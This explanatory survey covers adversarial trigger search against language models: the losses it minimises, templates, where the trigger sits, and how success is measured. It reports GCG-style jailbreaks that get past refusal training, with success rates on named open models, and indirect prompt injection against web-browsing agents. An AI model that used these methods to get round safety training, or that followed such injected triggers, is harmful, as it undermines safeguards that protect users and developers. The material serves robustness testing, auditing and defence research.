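# Adversarial trigger optimization for language models: the search problem and the model access it assumes

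## What an adversarial trigger is and what the search works with

An adversarial trigger is a short sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that steers a language model's output when added to the model's input. A computer search chooses the sequence only for its effect, so many triggers read as gibberish. Researchers use triggers to test how easily a model goes wrong and to learn what it has picked up in training.

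Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) gave the idea its name in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Some of the models they attacked were built for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A person is making music". On the entailment examples in SNLI, a standard collection of such pairs, the models chose the correct label 89.94% of the time. Adding the same word to the start of every hypothesis reduced that to 0.55%.

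The search used two models and one portion of the data. Wallace and colleagues then tested the resulting words on new examples and on a third model. Each of the five best words reduced the accuracy of all three models to between 0.03% and 1.51%. The words were therefore universal, meaning they worked on inputs outside the search, and they transferred, meaning they worked on a model outside the search.

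The triggers were less effective on contradiction examples, where the best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. The successful words also appear unusually often in SNLI hypotheses with a particular label. When Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and prepended words strongly associated with the contradiction label, one model's accuracy on entailment examples still dropped to between 1.45% and 3.77%. Counting words would have worked nearly as well as the search here, and much of what the trigger exposed was a quirk of the dataset that the models had learned as a shortcut. This explanation did not hold for reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by marking a span in a paragraph. The best triggers the group built from word statistics were only slightly better than inserting the target answer alone, so the searched triggers must have exploited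 something that simple word associations do not capture.

### From text to a loss

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary, commonly tens of thousands of entries long or more. The model stores a vector for each entry, called the token's embedding, and after looking up the embeddings it computes only with vectors. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) distinguishes a discrete token, which belongs to the vocabulary, from a soft token, which is any vector of the right length, whether or not it corresponds to a word. Much of the difficulty of trigger search arises because nobody can type a soft token into a chat window.

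The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention moves information between token positions, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position. Both add their result to a running sum. The vector that stands at a given position after a given layer is an activation, and it is what people mean when they speak of a model's internal state. After the last layer the model produces logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

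p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Take a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens, "blue", "grey" and "green", and suppose that after the words "The sky is" it gives them the logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A classifier like the inference models above works in the same way, except that its scores are for labels instead of tokens.

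A model that writes text does so one token at a time. It computes the probabilities for the next token, a sampling rule selects one, the token joins the input, and the whole computation runs again. The probability of a longer string is therefore a product, in which each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write it as

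p(y_1 … y_H | x) = Π_i p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_(i−1))

with x for the input and y_1 to y_H for the tokens of the continuation.

The loss is the number that the search minimises, so it has to be small when the model does what the searcher wants. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of a chosen target string. Suppose the target is "grey today", and the toy vocabulary now includes "today", which follows "grey" with probability 0.5 (the new token's logit after "The sky is" is so low that the earlier probabilities barely change). The string has probability 0.24 × 0.5, or about 0.12, and the loss is about 2.10. If a trigger placed in front of "The sky is" raises the logit of "grey" from 1 to 3 and changes nothing else, the probability of "grey" rises to about 0.71 and the loss falls to about 1.04. Minimising this kind of loss is called token forcing. The model still may not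 write "grey today" when it runs, because the optimizer lowers the loss, which is only a stand-in for the behaviour.

The search still has to choose which trigger to try next, and trying them at random is impractical. A trigger of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take roughly 10^94 forms. Even changing a single token of an existing trigger leaves a million options, and scoring each exactly means running the model a million times. The gradient can guide the choice with less computation. It is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that number moved a little. If an embedding had just two numbers and the gradient were (0.5, −2), then raising the first number by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.005, and raising the second by 0.01 would lower it by about 0.02. A single backward pass, which retraces the model's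 computation from the loss to the input, yields all the slopes.

Following the gradient is nearly enough for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but tokens are discrete. Moving a token's embedding in the direction the gradient favours almost always produces a soft token, a vector that matches no token in the vocabulary. The common workaround is to write each token as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same embedding as a lookup, but, as *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains, the multiplication can be differentiated. The gradient then contains one number for every vocabulary entry at every position of the trigger, and an optimizer can use these numbers as rough estimates of how each replacement would change the loss. They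 are rough because the gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the current token, and the replacement may be far away. Computing them requires access to the model's parameters, which many searchers do not have.

### Neighbouring methods, and a different kind of trigger

Many strange prompts that change a model's behaviour were devised by people without an optimizer. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) treats human exploration as a strong baseline for finding a model's failures, though a laborious one that scales badly. People work from hunches about how the model will respond to a text, whereas an optimizer uses only the loss and can select a string that no person would have thought of writing.

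A second language model can also write the prompts. It can propose a prompt, receive feedback on how well it worked, and propose another. Alternatively, developers can train a model specifically to write such prompts, usually with reinforcement learning. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that the first approach can only reach text the proposing model would produce, and that the second needs extensive training before it yields anything. Direct search over tokens avoids both limits but tends to produce less readable text. The methods can be combined. Akar interrupts a search halfway, has another model rewrite the unreadable trigger as fluent text, and then resumes the search from the rewritten text.

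The confusion with backdoors is more serious because the literature on them also uses the word "trigger". A backdoor trigger is a sequence that someone planted by training the model to behave in a particular way whenever the sequence appears, and normally otherwise. An adversarial trigger exploits whatever the model happened to learn, without needing such tampering, and the person who finds it may have had no part in the training.

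But the same search can recover a planted trigger, and Ben-Tov and Sharif list detecting and extracting backdoors among its defensive uses. A planted sequence makes some output very likely, so a search that targets this output should find a low loss at that sequence. The investigator needs some idea of the output, however. Finding such a sequence is also weak evidence of tampering on its own, because the words that made the inference models fail had the effect one would expect of a backdoor even though nobody had planted them.

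### Lineage and range of uses

The earliest method in this line is *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which changed single characters in a news story so that a classifier would file it under the wrong heading. It used one forward and one backward pass to estimate which change would most increase the classifier's loss, and each story needed its own changes. Wallace and colleagues (2019) used the same estimate to search for a sequence of tokens that would work when added to any input. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a variant of that search to draw knowledge out of models. Zou and colleagues (2023) extended AutoPrompt with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which considers replacements at all positions of the trigger in each step, whereas AutoPrompt chooses one position beforehand. GCG overcame the safety training of chat models often enough to become a common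 baseline for robustness tests. Later software collects these methods. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) offers twelve attack algorithms through one interface, including some that use hand-written or model-written prompts. Ben-Tov and Sharif's TROPT gathers 17 optimizers on the premise that they all solve the same algorithmic problem. Its users choose a model, a loss, an optimizer and a set of inputs separately, and can swap any one of them for a compatible alternative.

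Robustness testing was the original purpose, and HotFlip shows how the attack can also be used in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a news classifier on examples altered by HotFlip. The attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the error rate on ordinary text fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random character changes instead left the attack's success rate at 95.63%, so most of the improvement came from using gradients to choose the changes. A 69% attack success rate still makes for a very weak defence. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test-time attack searching more thoroughly than the faster version they used in training to save computation.

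Shin and colleagues searched for triggers that produce correct answers rather than errors. They tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in blanks, could judge the sentiment of film reviews without further training. Each input contained a review, a few trigger tokens and a blank, and the search looked for tokens that would make the model fill the blank with a word of the right sentiment. Accuracy on test reviews was as follows.

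| Model | Hand-written prompt | Searched trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% |

Anyone who judged BERT only by the hand-written prompt would have badly underrated it. Search is useful for auditing because a prompt may fail only because of its wording, so any prompt gives just a lower bound on what a model knows. The comparison somewhat favours the search, which used labelled training examples and two days on eight graphics cards, while the group wrote the single manual prompt from intuition. Ben-Tov and Sharif also list checks for toxic output and memorised text as auditing uses.

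The target can also be a picture. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried to recover the unknown prompt behind a generated picture by searching for a string whose embedding lies close to the picture's. When given the string they found, an image generator produced a similar picture. The demonstration was small. The recovered words may not be the ones the original user typed, because the loss rewards any string that matches the picture.

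Akar used internal activations as the target of the search. A known way to make a model answer in German is to add a fixed vector to its activations while it writes, which requires access to the model's internals at every step. Akar recorded the activations that this intervention produces and searched for a trigger, placed after the user's prompt, that would produce nearly the same ones. On the German task, the trigger reproduced the effect almost perfectly. After the search, anyone can use the trigger by sending the model text.

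Cardoso and colleagues search for the input that most strongly activates a chosen internal feature, to learn what the feature responds to. The standard method is to run a large body of text through the model and note which passages activate the feature. This is efficient for surveying thousands of features at once but inefficient for a handful. It also can't separate two properties that always occur together in the corpus, such as a topic and the language of the texts about it, whereas a search can construct inputs that the corpus lacks. All these applications may pose the same formal problem, but they aren't necessarily identical in practice. When Cardoso and colleagues applied GCG to features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they found that success depended heavily on the starting sequence and that parallel searches often ended at drastically different losses.

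## Posing the search as loss minimisation over templated inputs

Attacks on classifiers, knowledge probes and the recovery of a picture's prompt all fit one formula. Ben-Tov and Sharif write the goal of the search as

t* = argmin_{t ∈ T} Σ_{i=1…N} L(M(p_i + t + s_i), y_i)

where the plus sign between texts joins them end to end. The formula covers N templates, each of which is a fixed input with an open slot. In template number i, p_i is the text before the slot and s_i is the text after it. The trigger t fills the slot, and it is the same trigger in every template. M is the model and y_i is the target for that template. L is the loss, for instance the negative log-probability of a target string. T is the feasible set, meaning the token sequences that the searcher allows as triggers, such as all sequences of 20 tokens. "Argmin" picks out the member of T with the smallest sum, and t* is the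 name for it.

The formula defines the best trigger but gives no method for finding it. An optimizer returns the best trigger it tested, which may be far from t*.

Suppose a user asks a chat model "What should I pack for Oslo?" and the target is a reply in German. If the trigger comes after the question, it is a suffix, so p_i is the question and s_i contains only the closing tokens of the chat template. As Akar explains, the software wraps each message in this template, whose extra tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The closing tokens always follow the trigger, so they are part of s_i wherever the trigger is placed. If the trigger comes before the question, it is a prefix, and p_i is empty. If the trigger is in the middle of a long document, both p_i and s_i contain text from the document.

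The search uses templates because the searcher controls only the slot. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) studies a model that operates a web browser. At each step, the browsing software builds a prompt from its own instructions, the user's request and the text of the current page. Someone who can only post a comment on that page controls a small stretch in the middle of the prompt. The request changes from user to user, and the rest of the page may change too, so a trigger that needs one exact surrounding text would almost never work. Similarly, an auditor testing whether a phrase misleads a review classifier in general needs to try it in many different reviews.

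### What the sum selects

In an example with three templates and two triggers, the target has probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 under trigger A, and 0.50 on each template under trigger B. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target, which gives the following values.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 0.11 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.10 |
| Trigger B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |

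A search on the first template alone picks A, because 0.11 is lower than 0.69. A search on the sum picks B. (The entries for A add up to 6.11 only because of rounding.)

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a single bad template can raise the loss sharply. A trigger C with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05 has a sum of 3.02, which is worse than B's, although C would produce the target in about 68% of runs across the three templates and B in only 50%. Which trigger is better depends on whether the searcher needs some effect on every template or a strong effect on most of them. The sum also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across templates. A trigger that gives the target a probability of 0.37 on every template has nearly the same sum as C.

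Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, describe a related problem with averaging the loss, which ranks triggers in the same order as summing it. The loss on the target string usually stays above zero even where a trigger already works, so the search can keep lowering the average through easy inputs while making too little progress on hard ones. They added two measures to the average: the share of training inputs with a loss below some threshold, and the mean loss over the hardest inputs. In one comparison, they changed only the rule for choosing the final trigger from a pool of finished ones. For all three optimizers they tried, triggers chosen with the two measures included succeeded more often on 200 test inputs than those chosen by average loss alone.

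### How many triggers there are

The number of possible triggers depends mostly on their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 one-token triggers, and a searcher working with a small model could test them all. Each further token multiplies the count by 100,000, so there are (10^5)^20 = 10^100 possible 20-token triggers. Cutting the vocabulary reduces the count much less than shortening the trigger does. Restricting the search to 10,000 tokens still leaves 10^80 possible 20-token triggers.

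Many optimizers therefore start from some trigger and change it a little at a time. About 2 million triggers differ from the current one in a single token (20 positions times 99,999 replacements), and roughly 1.9 trillion differ in two. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GCG with its original settings, it tested 512 candidates per step, or about one in 3,900 of the single-token changes. Over 500 steps this comes to 256,000 candidates, far fewer than the single-token changes possible for one trigger. The outcome depends on which few hundred candidates the optimizer tests at each step, and much of the difference between optimizers is in how they choose them.

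Small steps can also leave a search stuck at a trigger that no single replacement improves, even though much better triggers exist. This may be why the parallel searches of Cardoso and colleagues so often ended at very different losses.

### Training templates and held-out templates

Because there are so many possible sequences and only a handful of templates, a search can easily find a trigger that relies on quirks of those templates, such as one odd word next to the slot. The loss on the training templates can't reveal this. The usual remedy in machine learning is to keep some templates out of the search and test the finished trigger on them. The trigger's universality is how well it performs on these held-out templates.

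Ben-Tov and Sharif measure a trigger's universality on chat models by adding the finished trigger to 100 held-out instructions, having a grading model score each response, and averaging the scores. This measures what the chat model writes and not just the loss. Optimizing one trigger on ten instructions at once, rather than on one, raised the score for most of the variants they tried, except those that relied on a hand-written template.

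A high score on held-out templates is weak evidence that a trigger will work on inputs of a different kind. Johnson and colleagues ran two relevant experiments. In the first, the page stayed the same and the user's request varied. They optimized each trigger on 25 requests, and on all five pages it worked on more than 80% of 200 test requests. In the second, the page varied, and one trigger worked on 7 of the 8 pages used in the search but only 3 of 11 held-out pages. These samples are small, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to chance. The experiments also differ in their targets and in the number of training templates, so they do not isolate the cause. The gap may arise because a new page changes far more of the text around the slot than a new request does, and because the search used only eight pages.

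Some failures in the first experiment occurred because the request had one obvious correct response, such as clicking a link that the user had named. The text around the slot already made that response very likely, and the trigger had to overcome it. The same trigger can therefore be strong in one template and weak in another, even if it contributes the same amount in both, because the competing outputs differ. Training templates should include such hard cases if the trigger will be used in them later.

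#### Spreading the cost over many templates

Using more templates improves the search but slows it down. Testing a candidate requires one run of the model per template, so testing 512 candidates on 50 templates takes 25,600 runs per step. A common way to save computation is to draw a small batch of templates at random at each step and average the loss over the batch. With five templates per batch, each step would take 2,560 runs. Ben-Tov and Sharif used such batches to optimize a trigger for a text classifier on 50 messages. The trigger changed the classifier's label on the vast majority of 1,953 messages not used in the search.

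Sampling a new batch of templates at each step makes the loss noisy. A batch of easy templates produces a low loss with almost any trigger, so a fall in the loss from one step to the next may come from the batch rather than the new token. Comparisons within a step are sound because all candidates are scored on the same batch. To choose among triggers from different steps, the searcher should score them again on a common set of templates.

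Another way is to enlarge the set of templates gradually. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds a new template only when the trigger works on all the current ones. Early steps therefore take little compute, and there are never many unsolved templates at once. But the order of the templates could affect the result, because the trigger is initially optimized on only the first few.

#### Searching without real inputs

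A searcher may have the model but no examples of the inputs it normally receives. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) generates substitutes from the model itself. For each class of a classifier, the method starts with a string of repeated filler words and uses gradients to replace them until the classifier is highly confident that the string belongs to that class. The result is called a class impression, and varying the length and opening words yields a few hundred of them. The method then runs an ordinary trigger search on the class impressions instead of real texts, looking for a trigger that makes the classifier predict a different class.

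The impressions hardly resemble real inputs. Those for positive film reviews are just lists of enthusiastic words, and those for natural language inference make no sense to a reader. They still worked well in the search. On sentiment classification, 300 generated strings replaced 900 real reviews, with the following effect on accuracy.

| Reviews under attack | No trigger | Trigger from real reviews | Trigger from class impressions |
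|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Negative | 80.3% | 7.9% | 8.1% |

For the inference task, 400 generated examples replaced 9,000 real ones, and a single word lowered accuracy on entailment examples from 90.95% to less than 0.6%.

The sentiment result is less striking than it looks in the table. The two triggers for positive reviews share two of their three words, and both contain openly negative words, although Singla and colleagues had meant to exclude words that carry sentiment. Classifying a review as negative because it contains a negative word is a fairly ordinary mistake, and an attacker can provoke it without detailed knowledge of real reviews. The inference result also fits this explanation, since single words had been so effective against inference models in earlier work.

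Wallace and colleagues also found that, with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, leaving the user's text out of the search gave about the same results as including it. But they had also switched to a small set of hand-written target texts, so the comparison changed two things at once. Real templates seem to matter least when the trigger's effect depends little on the surrounding text. The failures on unseen web pages suggest that this condition won't hold for long, varied inputs.

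### Where the trigger should sit

In a model that writes text, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A prefix can therefore change the activations at every token of the user's prompt. The tokens of a suffix can attend to the whole prompt but can't change its activations. Searching for a suffix also takes less computation, because the optimizer can compute the prompt's activations once and reuse them for all candidates, instead of recomputing them for each new prefix.

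GCG originally placed its trigger after the request, as a suffix, and much of the later work did the same. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) compared prefixes with suffixes on five open models. They ran GCG once to produce prefixes and once to produce suffixes for 100 requests that chat models should refuse. They then measured how often each trigger succeeded in the position where the search had placed it, and how often it succeeded in at least one of the two positions.

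| Model | Prefix, in place | Prefix, either position | Suffix, in place | Suffix, either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

The prefix did better than the suffix by 15 points on Qwen but worse by 23 points on Mistral. With 100 requests per model, the other gaps are small enough that repeating the experiment might reverse them.

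Eddoubi and colleagues emphasize the results that count a success in either position, where prefix-optimized triggers overtake suffix-optimized ones on DeepSeek and Vicuna. They conclude that tests with a fixed position underestimate how often triggers succeed. But counting either position gives each trigger two attempts, and a second attempt can raise the success rate but not lower it. A fairer comparison would also give the fixed-position trigger a second attempt, perhaps with a trigger from a different random start. Some of the gains are still too large to dismiss. When the group tried suffixes optimized on Llama 2 against Vicuna, 24% worked at the end of the prompt and 73% worked in at least one position. Moving the trigger to the front clearly mattered there, but measuring how much the optimized tokens contributed would require testing an unoptimized string at the front.

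Jeong and colleagues looked at the positions in between. A prompt of L tokens has L + 1 places where a trigger could go, and in a pilot study they tried all of them for 50 prompts on Llama 2 7B. At each place, they inserted five tokens and ran GCG for 100 steps. Inserting the tokens at the end of the prompt never gave the lowest final loss.

This is weak evidence against the suffix. If a prompt had 15 possible places and all were equally good, the end would win about three times in 50 prompts. Zero wins suggests that the end is somewhat worse than a typical place, at least for short triggers and brief searches, but doesn't establish that it is a bad choice. The pilot also offers no better default, because the winning place varied widely from prompt to prompt.

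Trying every place is too slow for routine use, but the group found that the loss tended to be lower where the inserted tokens received more attention from the closing tokens of the chat template. Their method inserts probe tokens everywhere, measures this attention in one run of the model, and divides 20 trigger tokens among the places accordingly. GCG or another optimizer then searches for the tokens. This differs from the problem in the formula because the trigger is now in several pieces with fixed text between them. The method also assumes a searcher who can write between the words of the prompt, which the author of a web comment can't do.

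Averaged over six open models, the success rate of GCG rose from 66.7% to 80.0%. The average conceals a sharp division.

| Model | GCG, suffix | GCG, tokens spread over the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 80% |
| Llama 2 13B | 58% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 86% |
| Vicuna 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 | 68% | 68% |

The three Llama models gained 20 to 28 points, and the other three gained at most 6. Spreading the tokens also improved the average for each of four other optimizers, by 6.3 to 24.6 points, but the changes on Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 were mostly small and several were negative. Mistral and Vicuna may have had less to gain because the suffix already worked on most prompts, but Qwen2.5 had plenty of room to improve and gained nothing with GCG.

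Jeong and colleagues' attention shortcut may undervalue the front of the prompt, which was the better place on Qwen2.5. Their score measures attention only in the upper half of the layers, and Eddoubi and colleagues found that successful prefixes on Llama 2 received little attention in the later layers, where most of it went to the user's request.

The two studies also report different baselines for plain GCG with a suffix, which succeeded on 40% of requests to Llama 2 7B in one and 52% in the other. The studies used different samples of requests and different rules for judging success, which apparently moved the result by 12 points. Many of the reported effects of position are smaller than this. The evidence supports trying more than one position on a given model, but not a general rule about which is best.

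### The unoptimized-trigger control

The search chooses the trigger t, but a person writes the template text p_i and s_i, which can produce the target by itself. For example, if the target is a German reply and the template is "Please answer in German:" followed by a question and a slot for the trigger, nearly any trigger would score well, even a row of full stops. The low final loss would then be due to the instruction in the template, not the search.

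Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how large this effect can be. They tested an unoptimized trigger, one punctuation mark repeated twenty times, on 100 held-out instructions with Gemma 3 12B, an open chat model from Google. The trigger scored 2% when added directly to the instructions and 72% inside a template that other researchers had written by hand to get past refusals. Optimizing the trigger inside that template on single instructions added at most about 6 points to the mean score. When they optimized on ten instructions at once, two of the variants scored below the template with the unoptimized trigger.

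Without the control, the effect of the template could not be separated from the effect of the search. An optimized trigger inside the template might score 78%, compared with the 2% for a bare, unoptimized trigger. The 76-point difference would seem to come from optimization, although the template accounts for about 70 points of it.

Search may still help despite this result. The template had already raised the score to 72%, so search could add at most 28 points. A trigger optimized on one instruction may also have lowered the loss on that instruction considerably without helping on the other hundred. The test also covered only one model and one template, which was chosen because it was known to be strong. In Wallace and colleagues' reading comprehension tests, triggers found by search did better than a similar control, which used the target answer alone.

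The effect of the starting text inside the slot can also be mistaken for the effect of the search. Some searches start from hand-written text instead of random tokens. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments, this more than doubled the median score and made scores vary much more between runs. The proper baseline for such a search is the score of the starting text before the first step.

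## What the loss measures and where it misleads

An unoptimized control shows how much the search contributed to a result, but not whether the search minimized the right objective. For models that generate text, the search usually minimizes the token-forcing loss.

### Token forcing

The negative logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, with x for the input (trigger included) and y_1 to y_H for the target:

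L = −log p(y_1 … y_H | x) = −Σ_j log p(y_j | x, y_1 … y_(j−1))

In the earlier example of a German reply to "What should I pack for Oslo?", the target is the opening "Für Oslo brauchst" ("For Oslo you need"), which is three tokens long in this toy model.

| Target token | Probability, given everything before it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Für | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Oslo | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| brauchst | 0.80 | 0.22 |
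| Whole target | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The unlikely first token accounts for more than half of the loss. Raising its probability from 0.25 to 0.50 would lower the loss by 0.69, while raising the last token's probability from 0.80 to 0.99 would lower it by only 0.21.

The value for "Oslo" is its probability after "Für", a word the model would write only a quarter of the time. Instead of having the model generate the target, the optimizer appends it to the input and runs the model once over the whole text. Later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so the logits at each position are the same as if the text ended there. The logits at the last token of the original input score "Für", those at "Für" score "Oslo", and those at "Oslo" score "brauchst". These are the prefill logits, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) calls this way of scoring by its standard name, teacher forcing.

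Computing the loss takes a single run of the model, so it is much faster than generating a reply, which needs a new run for every token. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) timed both on one graphics card in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. Scoring 512 candidates against a 26-token target took about 1.2 seconds, or about 2 milliseconds per candidate, while generating a single reply of about 20 tokens took 0.25 seconds. Part of the per-candidate difference comes from scoring many candidates in parallel.

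Supplying the earlier tokens can also make the loss misleading. Suppose trigger A gives each of the three target tokens a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 1.53. Trigger B gives them 0.3, 0.95 and 0.95, for a loss of 1.31, so the search selects B. But under B, the English word "For" has a probability of 0.5 as the first token. If the model always writes its most likely token, it produces the whole target under A. Under B its reply starts with "For", and the high probabilities of the later German words have no effect because they were computed with the first target token already in place.

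Xiao and colleagues use the sum, while *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the number of target tokens. With one fixed target, the sum and the mean rank triggers identically. With several templates whose targets differ in length, the sum gives more weight to the longer targets.

### Other losses and the signals they read

An optimizer can use the gradient of a loss only if every step of the computation from the trigger's embeddings to the loss is differentiable. Generating text is not differentiable, because a small change in the logits either leaves the chosen token unchanged or replaces it with another. The following are the main losses in Ben-Tov and Sharif's catalogue.

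| Loss | Signal it reads | Low when | Differentiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token forcing | Prefill logits | The target string is likely | Yes |
| Margin | Prefill logits | Each target token outscores all others | Yes |
| Distillation | Prefill logits | The probabilities match those of a teacher model | Yes |
| Class cross-entropy | Class logits | A classifier favours the target class | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | Output embedding | The embedding points in the target's direction | Yes |
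| Attention term | Attention weights | Chosen positions attend strongly to the trigger | Yes |
| Activation term | Activations | The internal state matches a chosen state or direction | Yes |
| First-token log-probability | Log-probability of one output token | The reply is likely to start with a chosen token | Only if computed from the logits |
| Judge's score | Generated text | A second model finds the wanted behaviour in the text | No |

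The margin loss, also known as the Carlini-Wagner loss, addresses the problem with trigger B. One common form charges each target token

max(0, κ + max_{v ≠ y_j} z_v − z_(y_j))

where z is a logit and κ is the required margin. The charge disappears once the target token's logit exceeds that of its best competitor by κ. With κ at zero, trigger A has no loss left, while B still pays for its first token. Çakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, use a positive margin because their search works with soft tokens. A confident lead is more likely to survive when the search exchanges the soft tokens for real ones.

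Distillation replaces the one correct token at each position with a teacher model's probabilities q for every token. The loss is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ_v q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)), where p holds the probabilities of the model under study. If the teacher puts all its probability on one token, this reduces to −log p of that token, which is the token-forcing loss. If the teacher divides its probability equally between "Für" and "Klar", a model that does the same has a distillation loss of zero but a token-forcing loss of 0.69, whichever of the two words the searcher chose as the target.

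Class cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of one label, so it is token forcing with a single token and a very small vocabulary. Cosine similarity is for models that output a vector. For vectors a and b it equals a·b/(|a||b|), and the optimizer minimises its negative, so the best possible loss is −1. A loss far from that minimum can still be good enough, as when Ben-Tov and Sharif recovered prompts from pictures. Their 20-token triggers reached only −0.63 and −0.66, yet the regenerated pictures resembled the originals.

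The next two losses are computed from the model's attention weights and activations. *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) averages the last-layer attention from the target positions to each trigger token and rewards a high average. Because this term doesn't specify what the model should write, *AttnGCG* adds it, with a weight, to the token-forcing loss. Akar sums the squared differences between the current and desired activations over several token positions and four layers. A related method uses cosine similarity instead, which ignores vector length. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have the maximum cosine similarity of 1 but a squared difference of 81.

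The first-token log-probability is the first term of the token-forcing sum. Ben-Tov and Sharif list it as non-differentiable, presumably because they take it from a finished output. Someone with the model's parameters can compute it from the logits and differentiate it. A judge model's score comes closest to measuring the behaviour, but it requires complete generated text. Geisler and colleagues mention a workaround by Wichers and colleagues, who replace the sampled tokens with soft mixtures so that a gradient can pass through both the model and the judge.

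### A low loss without the behaviour

Token forcing measures the probability of an opening, but the searcher usually wants something about the whole reply. The two are related by

P(behaviour) = P(opening) × P(behaviour | opening) + P(other openings) × P(behaviour | other openings)

and the loss depends only on P(opening). In the Oslo example, trigger C might produce "Für Oslo brauchst" 60% of the time, with the model then usually switching back to English, so that only 10% of these replies are in German throughout. If 5% of the replies with other openings are in German, C succeeds in 8% of runs. Trigger D might produce the opening only 5% of the time but lead to a German reply in 80% of runs, whatever the first words are. The loss is 0.51 for C and 3.00 for D, so the search would discard the far better trigger.

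Both kinds of error occur in practice. Geisler and colleagues show a trigger found by GCG that made Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, begin with the target opening more than 60% of the time, but the model then continued the reply without following through on that opening. They also tracked the token-forcing loss on the opening during a search on Llama 3 8B that scored complete replies as well as the opening. The loss fell at first, then rose again after the model's most likely reply had started to show the behaviour, because the trigger was now succeeding with replies worded differently from the target opening.

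Dinh Ho and colleagues encountered the problem while pursuing a more harmless goal, getting a model to answer from a document that contradicts what it has learned. In one example, a passage states that the BBC develops macOS, but the model answers Apple. The group used GCG to find a 20-token trigger to place after the passage, with the passage's answer as the target. On a set of such passages, the triggers changed nearly all the answers that three open models had kept despite the passages.

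The group had to read the answers in full to establish this, because the models often named the document's answer and then rejected it. Checking only the first words, or searching the reply for the answer, counts such replies as successes. The group had selected passages for which the true success rate without a trigger was zero, but both shortcuts gave rates well above zero. They also added a full stop and the end-of-turn token to the target, so that the loss covered stopping after the answer. Gemma needed the end-of-turn token, but it made no difference on the other two models.

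The effect also depended on which questions the loss covered. After a search on the single question of who develops macOS, the model could give the document's answer to that question but declined to say in which country the developer is based. A search whose loss included several such follow-up questions produced a trigger that also worked on follow-up questions outside the search. When the original question was asked again later in the conversation, the new answer persisted only if the loss had included that later turn. Extending the search on the first turn by the same amount did not help. A low loss on one answer was therefore poor evidence that the model had accepted the document's claim.

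The choice of success measure can hide the gap or exaggerate progress. Wang and colleagues scored GCG on seven open models with two methods. The average success rate was 74.1% when they checked for typical refusal phrases near the start of the reply, and 64.3% when GPT-4 judged whether the reply fulfilled the request. They attribute the difference to late refusals and incomplete replies. Akar saw a similar pattern when using activation matching to avoid refusals instead of to get answers in German. The method scored high on avoiding refusal phrases but had only partial success under a stricter classifier.

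Geisler and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger effect. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer can return a useless trigger. A defender may be able to exploit this. *Snare* (2026), which treats the loss as a differentiable proxy for a discrete goal, proposes a defence that changes the relative losses of different triggers. A search against such a model could keep lowering the loss while moving away from triggers that work.

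The token-forcing loss is still a useful guide on average, since optimizers that reach a lower loss tend to succeed more often. The mismatch between loss and success matters most when someone chooses between individual triggers or treats a failed search as proof that a model is robust.

### Changing the loss or changing the target

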